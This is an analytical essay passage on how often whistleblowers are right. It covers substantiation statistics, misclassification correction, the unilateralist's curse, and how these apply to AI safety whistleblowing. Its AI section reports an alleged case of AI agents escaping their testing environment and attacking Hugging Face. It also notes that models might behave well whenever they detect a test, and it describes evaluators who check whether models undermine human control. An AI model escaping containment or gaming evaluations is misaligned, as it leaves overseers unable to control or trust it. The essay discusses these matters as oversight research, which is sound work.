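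Part of this objection is about motives, but a person can report for selfish reasons and still be right. Bigus and Momsen model a manager who can prove that an executive has manipulated the company's earnings and threatens to report it to get a higher bonus. Others have warned that insiders may let a fraud grow before reporting it, to earn a larger reward. Both would be harmful and opportunistic, but neither involves a false allegation.

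The evidence does not support the claim that rewards lead employees to bypass their managers. In the False Claims Act data, higher rewards did not noticeably change the share of suits that began with an internal complaint (95% confidence interval −1.5 to +3.3 percentage points). About 30% of the suits from employees who went straight to the authorities settled, compared with 25% of those from employees who complained internally first.

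These figures cover only disputes that reached court, so they don't show whether rewards affect complaints that never become lawsuits. If companies resolve the clearest complaints internally, the internal complaints that reach court will tend to be the harder ones, which could explain why they settle less often.

The low settlement rate is also only weak evidence that claims are baseless. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) wrote in an earlier version of their paper that a settlement rate of only 30% raised the concern that rewards "trigger many meritless allegations". By 2021, they had added that suits without a settlement may instead have lacked strong enough evidence.

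Their estimates also suggest that a False Claims Act suit is a poor way to make quick money. A relator could expect about $140,000 on average, but that figure combines a few large rewards with many suits that paid nothing. Successful relators waited an average of four years for their money. Whistleblowers' annual income also fell by as much as $6,500 relative to that of similar colleagues. These prospects would discourage many people with invented claims, though perhaps not someone who files many suits at little cost.

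Supporters of rewards think the critics' concerns are exaggerated. Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021), in *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards*, complain that even "important institutional players" have made claims about rewards that have no empirical backing. In 2014, for example, British financial regulators told Parliament there was no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports, a claim Butler and colleagues call incorrect. Nyreröd and Spagnolo cite studies in which reward programs deterred aggressive financial reporting in the United States and tax offenses in Israel.

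These studies, and the billions of dollars that agencies have recovered with whistleblowers' help, show that reward programs receive valuable true reports. Supporters have therefore made a good case that rewards are useful, and the study of the three rulings makes it unlikely that the additional reports are mostly worthless. But a program could deter fraud and recover billions while also receiving thousands of false reports. Critics are right that rewards could increase false reports, though they haven't shown by how much.

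The harm from a false report also depends on who hears about it before anyone has checked it. If intake staff close a baseless tip, the accused company may never learn of it. The seal on a False Claims Act suit provides similar protection. But a public accusation can damage a company's reputation even if investigators later find nothing wrong.

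## What the rates imply about the error rate of a lone discloser

The harm done by unproven public accusations depends partly on how often the accusers are wrong. Lone disclosers, insiders who report or publish while colleagues with similar access stay silent, are the hardest to judge. No program publishes an error rate for them. The share of reports a program confirms limits how often reporters in general could be wrong, but the limits are wide unless we also know how well the program investigates. Whether lone disclosers are less reliable than other reporters depends largely on why their colleagues are silent.

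### From the confirmed share to the true share

Epidemiologists have a similar problem. A test for a disease misses some people who have it and flags some who don't, so the share who test positive differs from the share who are ill. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) shows how to derive it.

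An investigation is also an imperfect test. Let *s* be the share of reports that a program confirms and *p* the share that are true. The confirmed reports are a mixture of true ones, which the program recognizes at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and untrue ones, which it confirms by mistake at a rate of one minus its specificity:

*s* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

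*p* = (*s* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a program has a specificity of 98% and confirms 250 of 1,000 reports, so *s* is 25%. Then *p* is about 26% (0.23/0.88) if the program's sensitivity is 90%, but about 82% (0.23/0.28) if its sensitivity is only 30%.

| Sensitivity | Reports that are true | Reporters who are wrong | Unconfirmed reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
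| 90% | 26% | 74% | 3% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 21% |
| 30% | 82% | 18% | 77% |

The same published rate is therefore consistent with three-quarters of a program's reporters being wrong or with fewer than a fifth being wrong. The last column shows that an unconfirmed report is almost certainly untrue if sensitivity is 90%, but probably true if it is 30%.

The confirmed share sets a minimum for the share of reports that are true. Even if this program recognized every true report, 23% of the reports would have to be true to produce its results. There is no useful maximum, because the program's sensitivity could be as low as 25%, in which case every report would be true. A confirmed share of 25% is thus good evidence against the claim that almost all reporters are wrong, but it can't refute the claim that almost all are right.

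The minimum share of true reports depends on the program rarely confirming untrue ones. If it confirmed 20% of untrue reports instead of 2%, as few as 6% of its reports might be true. This is a reason to be cautious about rates that count settlements as successes.

Very low confirmation rates are even less informative about how many reports are true. If a program does better than chance and confirms 1% of reports, it confirms no more than 1% of the untrue ones. Suppose it confirms only 0.1% of untrue reports, a specificity of 99.9%. Then 1% of its reports are true if it confirms 90% of the true ones (its sensitivity), but 47% are true if it confirms only 2% of them. The sensitivity of the SEC's awards is probably closer to 2% than to 90%.

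The estimator assumes that someone has measured sensitivity and specificity on reports like the ones in question. If investigators can confirm some kinds of reports more easily than others, each kind needs its own calculation. The calculation also requires a rule for whether a partly accurate report counts as true. If a program is as likely to confirm an untrue report as a true one, its results contain no information about whether reports are true, and the formula divides by zero.

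A corrected rate can be imprecise even when the test's sensitivity and specificity have been measured. Edwards and colleagues apply the method to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. An earlier study had compared the rapid test with a more reliable one and found a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, less than half the original figure, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people. Whistleblower programs don't have even these measurements, though random audits of their reports could provide them.

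### The unilateralist's curse

The estimator applies to reporters as a group. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a theoretical reason to expect people who act alone to be wrong more often than the group. Under the unilateralist's curse, an act that any one of several well-meaning people can take alone happens more often than it should, because the person who most overestimates its value decides whether it happens.

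"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives the example of a group of vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The details are soon widely known.

In their model, *N* people can each take an action that affects everyone. The action has a true value, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Nobody knows this value, so each person estimates it with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The errors are independent and average zero, so nobody is biased or selfish.

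Suppose the true value of an action is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the action would do good. The chance that at least one of N people does is 1 − 0.84ᴺ, which is about 50% for four people, 82% for ten and more than 99.9% for fifty. The highest estimate determines what happens, and it tends to get further above the true value as the group grows, even though the average estimate tends to get closer to it.

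Auctions have the same structure. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

If the action would do good, one or two overcautious people do little harm, because they can't stop the others from going ahead. The bias reverses when any one person can block the action. If ten engineers agree to publish a warning only if all ten sign it, one of them can block a warning that the other nine rightly support.

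Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone, and describe three ways to do so.

The simplest approach is to share evidence and reasoning with the others before deciding. An accountant who suspects fraud could ask a colleague with access to the same ledgers whether there is an innocent explanation. This may not be possible if she doesn't know who else has noticed, or if asking would expose her to retaliation. The group may also still disagree when everyone has the same information.

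People who can't consult each other can instead allow for the curse in their own estimates. Each person assumes they are the most optimistic member of the group and asks whether the action would still seem worthwhile. In a version of the model where harmful and beneficial actions are equally common, a person in a group of two should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and in a group of four only if it is above 1. Few people can put numbers on such judgments, but they can still follow the general rule that the more people who could have acted and haven't, the stronger their own evidence should be.

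The remaining approach is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, either by following existing laws and institutions or by holding a vote. If a vote is impossible, a person can try to predict how it would go. American microbiologists deferred to a collective decision in 1974, when they paused recombinant DNA research until attendees at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed on safety guidelines.

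If the accountant reports confidentially to a regulator, she already follows much of this advice. She asks an institution to investigate, without deciding herself that her employer is guilty or that the public should know. Publishing the accusation herself would be much closer to the action in the model, because she would make the decision alone and nobody could undo it.

### Where the curse may not apply

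The unilateralist's curse depends on people acting on their own estimates without correcting for the curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore argues against treating it as a flaw in collective action that affects all agents. Bostrom and colleagues largely agree, since their second remedy lets sufficiently rational people avoid the problem without communicating. The remaining disagreement is about how many real people reason this way.

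A more serious objection is that imagining a vote among his colleagues would have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret account of the Vietnam War, to the press. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would do harm.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss this case and offer several replies. One is that people may remember successful dissenters better than those who caused harm. Another is that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted to see the papers. This second reply matters for whistleblowing in general, because the people with access to an organization's secrets are rarely neutral. They may depend on the organization for their income, and those who objected most strongly may already have left.

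Their most important concession is that the curse can be useful when other pressures already discourage people from acting. If fear silences nine out of ten people who ought to speak, the boldest acting too readily may bring the total closer to the right level. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this point and treats it as an admission that history does not support the case for conformity. That is a little too strong, because Bostrom and colleagues write that it is "not at all clear" that conformity would have made history better, which leaves open that it might have.

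This exception may well apply to whistleblowing. A worker can lose her job for reporting fraud, while most of the benefit goes to other people. The model leaves out such personal risks.

### Wrong about the facts or wrong about disclosure

A discloser can be wrong about the facts, as the doctor in Liechtenstein was when he suspected a colleague of euthanasia, or right about the facts but wrong to think that disclosing them would do more good than harm. The curse in its original form covers both kinds of mistakes because it concerns the value of an action, but substantiation rates provide evidence only about mistakes about the facts.

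A disclosure can be accurate and still do harm. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published the mechanism. They believed that nuclear secrecy was fueling the Cold War by keeping the public out of the debate. Critics feared that the article would help other countries build the bomb, in which case its accuracy made it more dangerous.

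In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium atoms could lead to a weapon of unprecedented power, and he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on such a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British atomic program. He was right about the physics, but he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, which was part of his reason for telling them.

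An investigator who checked only whether the claims were true would have confirmed both disclosures. Even if a program substantiated every report it received, some of those reports could have done more harm than good. A rejected report can also do some good, as when the FAA rejected a medical officer's safety allegations but hired 26 more doctors after looking into them.

The second kind of mistake matters less for most reports to regulators. Legislators have already decided that people should report fraud to the tax authority, for example, and the authority can keep the information confidential. This mistake matters much more when someone publishes state secrets or a dangerous technical method. In those cases, a colleague may agree with the discloser about every fact and still stay silent because he thinks disclosure would be harmful.

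### What a colleague's silence is worth

Suppose 50 insiders have equal access to the evidence. If wrongdoing is real, each has a 60% chance of suspecting it. If it isn't, each has a 2% chance of suspecting it. Of those who suspect it, 10% speak up, and they all decide independently. In this case, only one of the 50 speaks up.

Each insider has a 6% chance of speaking if the wrongdoing is real (60% × 10%) and a 0.2% chance if it isn't (2% × 10%). The chance of hearing from exactly one of the 50 is therefore:

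- if the wrongdoing is real, 50 × 0.06 × 0.94⁴⁹, or 14.5%;
- if it isn't, 50 × 0.002 × 0.998⁴⁹, or 9.1%.

Exactly one person in a group of 50 speaking up is only about 1.6 times as likely if the wrongdoing is real as if it is imagined. Her accusation alone would be 30 times as likely if the wrongdoing were real, because people are 30 times as likely to suspect real wrongdoing as imagined wrongdoing. But each colleague's silence reduces that ratio by about 6%, and the silence of all 49 reduces it by about 95%.

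If only 1% of those who suspect wrongdoing would speak, the chances of hearing from exactly one person are 22.3% and 1.0%, a ratio of about 23 to 1. We would then expect nearly everyone else to stay silent whatever they believe, so their silence hardly counts against the speaker.

The odds that the wrongdoing is real depend on both these ratios and how likely it seemed before anyone spoke. The last column of the table assumes an initial chance of 10%.

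| Share of suspicious insiders who would speak | How far one speaker among 50 favors "real" | Chance that the wrongdoing is real |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 to 14 (favors "not real") | Under 1% |
| 10% | 1.6 to 1 | 15% |
| 5% | 7 to 1 | 44% |
| 1% | 23 to 1 | 71% |

A lone discloser is therefore most credible where people speak up least. It is fair to ask why nobody else has complained in an office where people complain freely, but fear of retaliation easily explains the silence where complaints end careers.

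The example also shows that the curse applies to factual errors. At a speaking rate of 10%, an innocent organization with 50 insiders has about a 10% chance of producing at least one mistaken discloser, and one with 500 insiders has a 63% chance. Over the years, a large organization should expect a few sincere but mistaken accusers even if it has done nothing wrong.

In a 2008 Norwegian study described in a review by the institute Fafo, 55% of employees who had seen wrongdoing reported it. Of those who reported, 83% told only people inside the organization, 13% went outside after trying internally, and 3% went outside first. So about 9% of those who saw wrongdoing reported it outside, including fewer than 2% who went there first. The two speaking rates in the example are close to these figures. Going straight to a regulator is so unusual that colleagues' failure to do the same is weak evidence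 against someone who does.

The figures are rough guides, since many of the problems in such surveys involve bad management and bullying. If more than half of suspicious employees tell a manager, as in the 2008 study, the model implies that a single internal complaint among 50 insiders is almost certainly mistaken. That conclusion is too strong, because the model assumes all 50 saw the same evidence and judged it separately.

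### When colleagues share sources, fears and bosses

Colleagues' suspicions often have the same source. Suppose false suspicions arise only when a misleading spreadsheet circulates, which happens in one innocent organization out of 30 and makes 60% of insiders suspicious. Each insider in an innocent organization still has a 2% chance of a false suspicion overall. But the evidence now favors "real" by 30 to 1 whether one, two, or ten insiders speak, so neither colleagues' silence nor additional accusers change the ratio. If suspicions were independent, a second speaker would raise the ratio from 1.6 to 51.

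Several accusers aren't always better evidence than one, because they may not be independent. In an answer quoted in Fafo's review, a Norwegian hospital manager described employees who repeatedly made false accusations against a leader because they wanted someone else in the job. A thorough review of the accusations had found them to be false. The researchers stressed that such cases were a clear minority in their material.

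Colleagues may also share the same fears. An outsider often can't tell whether 10% or only 1% of the people in an office who suspect wrongdoing would speak. If both rates are equally likely, one speaker among 50 favors the wrongdoing being real by 3.7 to 1. Managers with something to hide may intimidate their staff more than innocent ones do. If the speaking rate is 1% where the wrongdoing is real and 10% where it isn't, the ratio is 2.5 to 1. Although intimidation makes any disclosure less likely, it also helps explain why the other colleagues stayed silent.

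Survey answers support this explanation of silence but do not show that it is the only one. In a 2016 Norwegian survey, Fafo asked 173 people who had seen wrongdoing but not reported it why they had stayed silent, and let them give more than one reason.

| Reason for not reporting | Share |
|---|---|
| Expected too much unpleasantness | 39% |
| Had seen reporting take a heavy personal toll on others | 28% |
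| Expected damage to their careers | 20% |
| Were unsure whether it was really wrongdoing | 20% |
| Someone else had reported it | 17% |

Only the 20% who were unsure count against a lone discloser. The 17% who left reporting to someone else may have agreed with her completely. Fear was still the main reason for silence in a later survey of 3,955 people (Trygstad and Ødegård, 2019, *Whistleblowing in Norwegian working life 2018*). These surveys include only people who thought they had seen something wrong. They leave out colleagues who looked at the same evidence and saw nothing unusual, whose silence would be evidence against the accusation.

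*Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) offers an economic model for separating these groups. It divides people who have formed their own judgment into those who act on it, those who would act if they didn't fear for their reputations, and those who wouldn't act even if nobody were watching. For example, if 30 of the 50 insiders suspect wrongdoing, three might speak, 15 might keep quiet out of fear, and 12 might think it isn't their business.

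The model also treats forming a judgment as a choice. People have less reason to work out whether something is wrong if they don't expect to act on the answer. In an office where nobody speaks up, many colleagues may never have looked closely enough to have an opinion. The 60% chance of noticing real wrongdoing would then be too high, and their silence would be weaker evidence than the example implies.

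Unequal access has a similar effect. If only five of the 50 insiders can see the relevant accounts and one of them speaks, the silence of the other 45 is irrelevant, and the ratio rises from 1.6:1 to about 24:1. But if the speaker is one of the 45, the silence of the five who can see the accounts is a good reason for doubt.

Lacking direct access doesn't mean that a person is usually wrong. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019) summarizes a study of more than 2 million internal reports at over 1,000 listed US companies. Managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate secondhand reports than firsthand ones. Secondhand reports may be true more often, perhaps because people pass on only the stories they find convincing. They may also be easier to confirm, since each implies at least one other witness to interview.

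Wrongdoers can also influence which offenses each witness sees. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models a boss who can commit offenses against two employees, each of whom sees only the offense against themselves. The employees want offenses punished but risk retaliation, especially if an accusation fails. They may also have private reasons to want the boss convicted or cleared.

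Suppose the punishment is severe, and a judge convicts a boss if he probably committed an offense against at least one of his two employees, without deciding which. In the model's equilibrium, the boss is then convicted only if both employees accuse him. Knowing this, he never commits both offenses. An employee who has been wronged can therefore infer that her colleague probably hasn't been, so she expects to be the only accuser and is less willing to speak. An employee who hasn't been wronged has more reason to think the other has, so she is more tempted to accuse him falsely.

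Both effects make accusations less informative. As the number of employees grows, the total information in their reports falls. If the judge instead considers each accusation separately, the offenses become independent and the reports become highly informative.

This result matters most for misconduct with individual victims, such as harassment. If a boss harassed only one employee, the others have nothing to report, so their silence is weak evidence that the accuser is lying. Silence is stronger evidence against a claim of falsified financial accounts, because everyone with access to the accounts sees the same entries.

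### Single and joint reporters in the data

Program statistics can't show how often lone disclosers are wrong, because they group lone disclosers with all other whistleblowers. The SEC counts a tip the same way whether the sender was the only witness or one of twenty. Under the False Claims Act, only the first person to file can sue, so a fraud known to an entire billing department may appear as the work of one relator. A single reporter may also have been the only person who knew, so the lack of other reports doesn't show that colleagues knew and stayed silent.

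Investigations make it even harder to separate lone disclosers from groups. A case that starts with one person can end with many once investigators interview colleagues who hadn't spoken. What those colleagues say when asked in confidence is much better evidence than their earlier silence.

Fafo's 2016 survey is a rare source that counts single and joint reports separately. Among managers, union representatives and safety delegates who had received a report in the previous year, 64% had heard from one worker, 26% from several together, 8% through a representative and 2% anonymously. Of all recipients, 89% shared the concern. Even if every recipient who did not share it had heard from a single worker, about 83% of those who heard from one worker would still have shared that worker's concern.

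That is a high level of agreement, but it isn't a substantiation rate. Recipients can share a concern without investigating it, and union representatives may be inclined to sympathize. Recipients also hear mainly about everyday work problems that they may have noticed themselves.

A direct test would compare substantiation rates for single and multiple reporters who had similar evidence about similar conduct. No such comparison seems to exist, and an overall rate is a poor substitute. For example, if 64% of a program's reports each come from a single person, the program could confirm 40% of all reports while confirming 60% of the joint reports and only 29% of the single ones.

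Even that gap wouldn't prove that single reporters are less accurate. Six in ten recipients in Trygstad and Ødegård's survey found whistleblowing cases difficult because they were often one person's word against another's. A second witness makes a true report easier to confirm. If the program's sensitivity were 90% for joint reports and 45% for single ones, with a specificity of 98% for both, the estimator would give a true share above 60% in each group.

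### Restraint or better investigation

Low substantiation rates may suggest that potential disclosers should be more cautious. People who report usually believe they are right, yet investigators confirm only a minority of reports in most programs. Someone about to accuse an employer in public might reasonably take this as a warning that a mistaken suspicion can feel convincing. The curse is a reason for even more caution if many others had the same information. Nearly a quarter of respondents in Trygstad and Ødegård's survey thought that Norway's whistleblowing law had made groundless accusations easier, although the survey measured opinion rather than how often such accusations occur.

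The case for restraint is strongest where investigators thoroughly checked specific claims, and much weaker where staff closed reports unread or because the law didn't cover them. A potential discloser should also give more weight to her own evidence than to an average that groups people as different as an engineer with a copy of a falsified test result and someone who sends a regulator hundreds of guesses.

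Low rates may instead reflect weak investigation, like the incomplete inquiries that auditors found at OSHA. If so, governments should respond by hiring more investigators. Lone disclosers would benefit most, because they have no second witness to make up for a superficial inquiry.

Both readings can be true of the same program. Suppose a program confirms 30% of true reports (its sensitivity), rejects 99.9% of false ones (its specificity), and confirms 1% of reports overall. It misses most of the true reports, yet only about 3% of all its reports are true. So even if an agency investigates badly, the people it turned away may still have been wrong.

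More thorough investigation would help show which reading fits better. Suppose a well-staffed team that confirms 90% of true reports reinvestigates a random sample from the program that confirms 25% of its reports. If the original investigators confirmed only 30% of the true reports, the confirmed share would rise to about 74%. If they had already confirmed 90% of them, the share would stay at about 25%, and the team could disprove many of the remaining reports.

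## How far the rates carry over to claims about AI safety

The laws that protect AI whistleblowers are so new that nobody has counted how often insiders' claims about AI safety turn out to be true. The nearest evidence comes from programs that deal with airlines, nuclear plants and fired accountants. How much of it applies to AI depends mostly on what the insider claims.

### Four kinds of claims

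An insider may claim that a company broke a law or a published commitment. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for "loss of control" dangers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group thinks this may have broken state law. Outsiders could make this claim because the missing documents should have been public. If a company skips a test whose results it would never have published, only an insider is likely to notice.

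Other claims are about punishment for speaking up. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that they had helped investigate a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Someone investigating retaliation would ask why OpenAI fired them, which is a different question from whether it neglects safety.

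An insider may also claim that a system already has a dangerous property. The best-documented recent example of such a claim is California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack that July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's experimental models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, and that the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped their testing environment. No court has ruled on these allegations. An employee who noticed those signs could have made the same claim weeks before the attack.

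Finally, an insider may forecast harm. A researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). US lawmakers responded by calling for new rules (Reuters, *'AI could kill all humans'*, 2026).

The researcher's statement combines a claim about what AI developers believe with a claim that they may be right. Anyone could check the first claim by surveying developers, but a survey would not confirm the danger, which nobody can check yet.

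### The closest program for each kind

| Claim | Closest data | Result there | Main reason the result may not carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company broke a law or commitment | FAA safety disclosures | Violations in 41% of decided cases | AI commitments are often vaguer than aviation rules |
| The speaker was punished | Sarbanes-Oxley complaints to OSHA | 1% merit findings, 19% settlements | Many warnings about AI concern lawful conduct |
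| A present system is dangerous | NRC concerns about reactors | 22% substantiated | Experts disagree about how to test AI systems |
| Future harm is likely | None | None | Investigators have nothing to confirm yet |

The FAA can compare a pilot's schedule with a written limit on working hours, but an AI company may have promised only "appropriate" testing, which lets it argue that some other test was enough. Breaking a voluntary promise also may not violate any rule, so an agency could dismiss an accurate report. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Once investigators have the company's test records, they should be able to settle most such claims within weeks.

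Retaliation claims need the least adjustment for technical expertise, because an investigator can read an email about a firing without knowing how a language model works. It is harder to decide whether the law protected the employee's warning. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a June 2024 open letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Lack of protected activity was already a common reason for losing Sarbanes-Oxley cases, and it could be even more common in AI cases.

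The sums at stake are also unusually large. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The company backed down after media coverage. An employee with that much to lose can afford a lawyer, and the employer has a strong reason to settle quietly, so merit findings could be even rarer than at OSHA.

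The rates need the most adjustment when applied to claims about present systems. A leaking pump usually keeps leaking until an inspector arrives, but a model might misbehave in only one run out of a thousand, or behave well whenever it detects a test. The company may also have replaced that version by the time anyone investigates, so it would need to keep old versions and their logs for the claim to be checked. A state attorney general's office, staffed mostly by lawyers, may also lack the kind of technical expertise that the NRC has in its nuclear engineers.

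### Why a forecast has no counterpart

All the rates in the earlier sections come from claims about past events or existing conditions. For example, a company either billed Medicare for a scan it never performed or it didn't, even if nobody can prove which. A forecast of catastrophe, however, is about an event that may be years away.

Waiting to see what happens gives limited evidence about whose forecast was right, because most forecasts are probabilities. Suppose a pessimistic researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 20%, and an optimistic one puts it at 1%. The pessimist has then given ten years without a catastrophe an 80% chance, and the optimist has given it 99%. If no catastrophe happens, the result favors the optimist by only about 1.2 to 1. Someone who had thought both equally credible should then give the pessimist about a 45% chance of having been right.

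In other fields, researchers judge forecasters by collecting hundreds of their predictions and checking whether events given a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time. Researchers can't use this method to test predictions of a catastrophe that has never occurred.

Investigators can still check a forecaster's reasons. The NRC can confirm that a pipe is cracked without waiting for an accident, and an evaluator can confirm that a company's monitoring misses half of its AI agents. Such findings make a forecast more reasonable, but experts who accept them may still disagree about how likely a disaster is.

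### The channels in late 2026

No authority appears to have published a count of AI whistleblower reports by early December 2026. The table describes the main laws and proposals.

| Channel | Who may report | Belief required | Who investigates | Required statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company broke the law | The company or the state attorney general | Yearly anonymized totals from 2027 |
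| EU AI Office's reporting tool, with the Whistleblower Directive's protection since August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through work | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | The AI Office for general-purpose models, national authorities for most other systems | No separate count; member states' totals only if available centrally |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | No channel of its own; state labor law protects current and former employees and contractors | Reasonable belief in a legal violation or a substantial and specific danger to the public | The public body that receives the report | None for whistleblower reports |
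| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Reasonable belief in a violation, a security vulnerability or a failure to address a serious danger | The Labor Department, for retaliation only | None |

SB 53 covers a small group of people. Winshell (2025) explains in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A security engineer who happens to discover that colleagues skipped a test may therefore fall outside the law. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a suspected legal violation, but the yearly AI totals would not include the report.

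The danger also has to be extreme. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A report that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to a few patients would probably not qualify.

California's first totals may reveal little about how accurate the reports are. The law requires information about the reports the attorney general has reviewed, but not a breakdown by outcome. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, and if they resolve most concerns there, those concerns won't be counted in the state's totals.

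The EU's AI Office opened its reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions, which should mean fewer reports fail because nobody can reach the sender. But the tool is for breaches of the AI Act, so a report about a frightening but lawful experiment might not qualify. The directive's duty to report statistics applies to member states, and the AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it would not have to publish how many reports it confirmed.

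New York's law creates duties for large AI developers, and employees who report a breach have to rely on the state's existing protections. Those protections cover more people than SB 53 does, but they will not produce a separate record of AI claims.

The federal bill had still not passed in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen its proposals for protecting AI whistleblowers. Congress has also been slow on other AI legislation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, describes three other AI bills with no timetable for a vote. If the whistleblower bill became law, the resulting figures would cover retaliation complaints, so they would be as poor a guide as OSHA's to whether the original warnings were correct.

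Congress could also weaken the state laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill in June that would override state AI laws for three years. If Congress passed a version that covered SB 53's reporting rules, California might stop publishing its totals soon after it starts.

### Evaluators inside the companies

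An authority that receives a technical claim needs someone who can check it. In 2026, AI companies began giving outside evaluators access to internal systems, and some of these evaluators could confirm or refute a whistleblower's claim.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that embedded evaluators "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). An investigator would do similar work to check a claim that a company had skipped a promised test.

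Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish all the evidence about its models' safety, because some would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators instead see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also wants evaluators to have relevant expertise and no equity in the company.

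Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR employees received this access and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

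Redactions were a smaller problem earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The difference may be due to the subject, since competitors would learn more from details of how Anthropic speeds up its research. A whistleblower's claim about a secret training method would probably be heavily redacted too.

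An evaluator can check a company's reasoning about risk as well as confirm that a document exists. METR (2026), for example, reviewed Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research. METR later updated its review and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report along similar lines.

OpenAI announced its own program in November 2026. The assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

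Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control, including whether they have already done so during internal use. If an employee claimed to have seen this happen, the team could check the company's records for it.

But the team would have trouble publishing what employees told it. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying it cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can confirm it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. The NRC substantiated the allegation about the Saint Lucie plant largely by interviewing about 75 people. Under Apollo's terms, a similar finding might never become public without the company's agreement.

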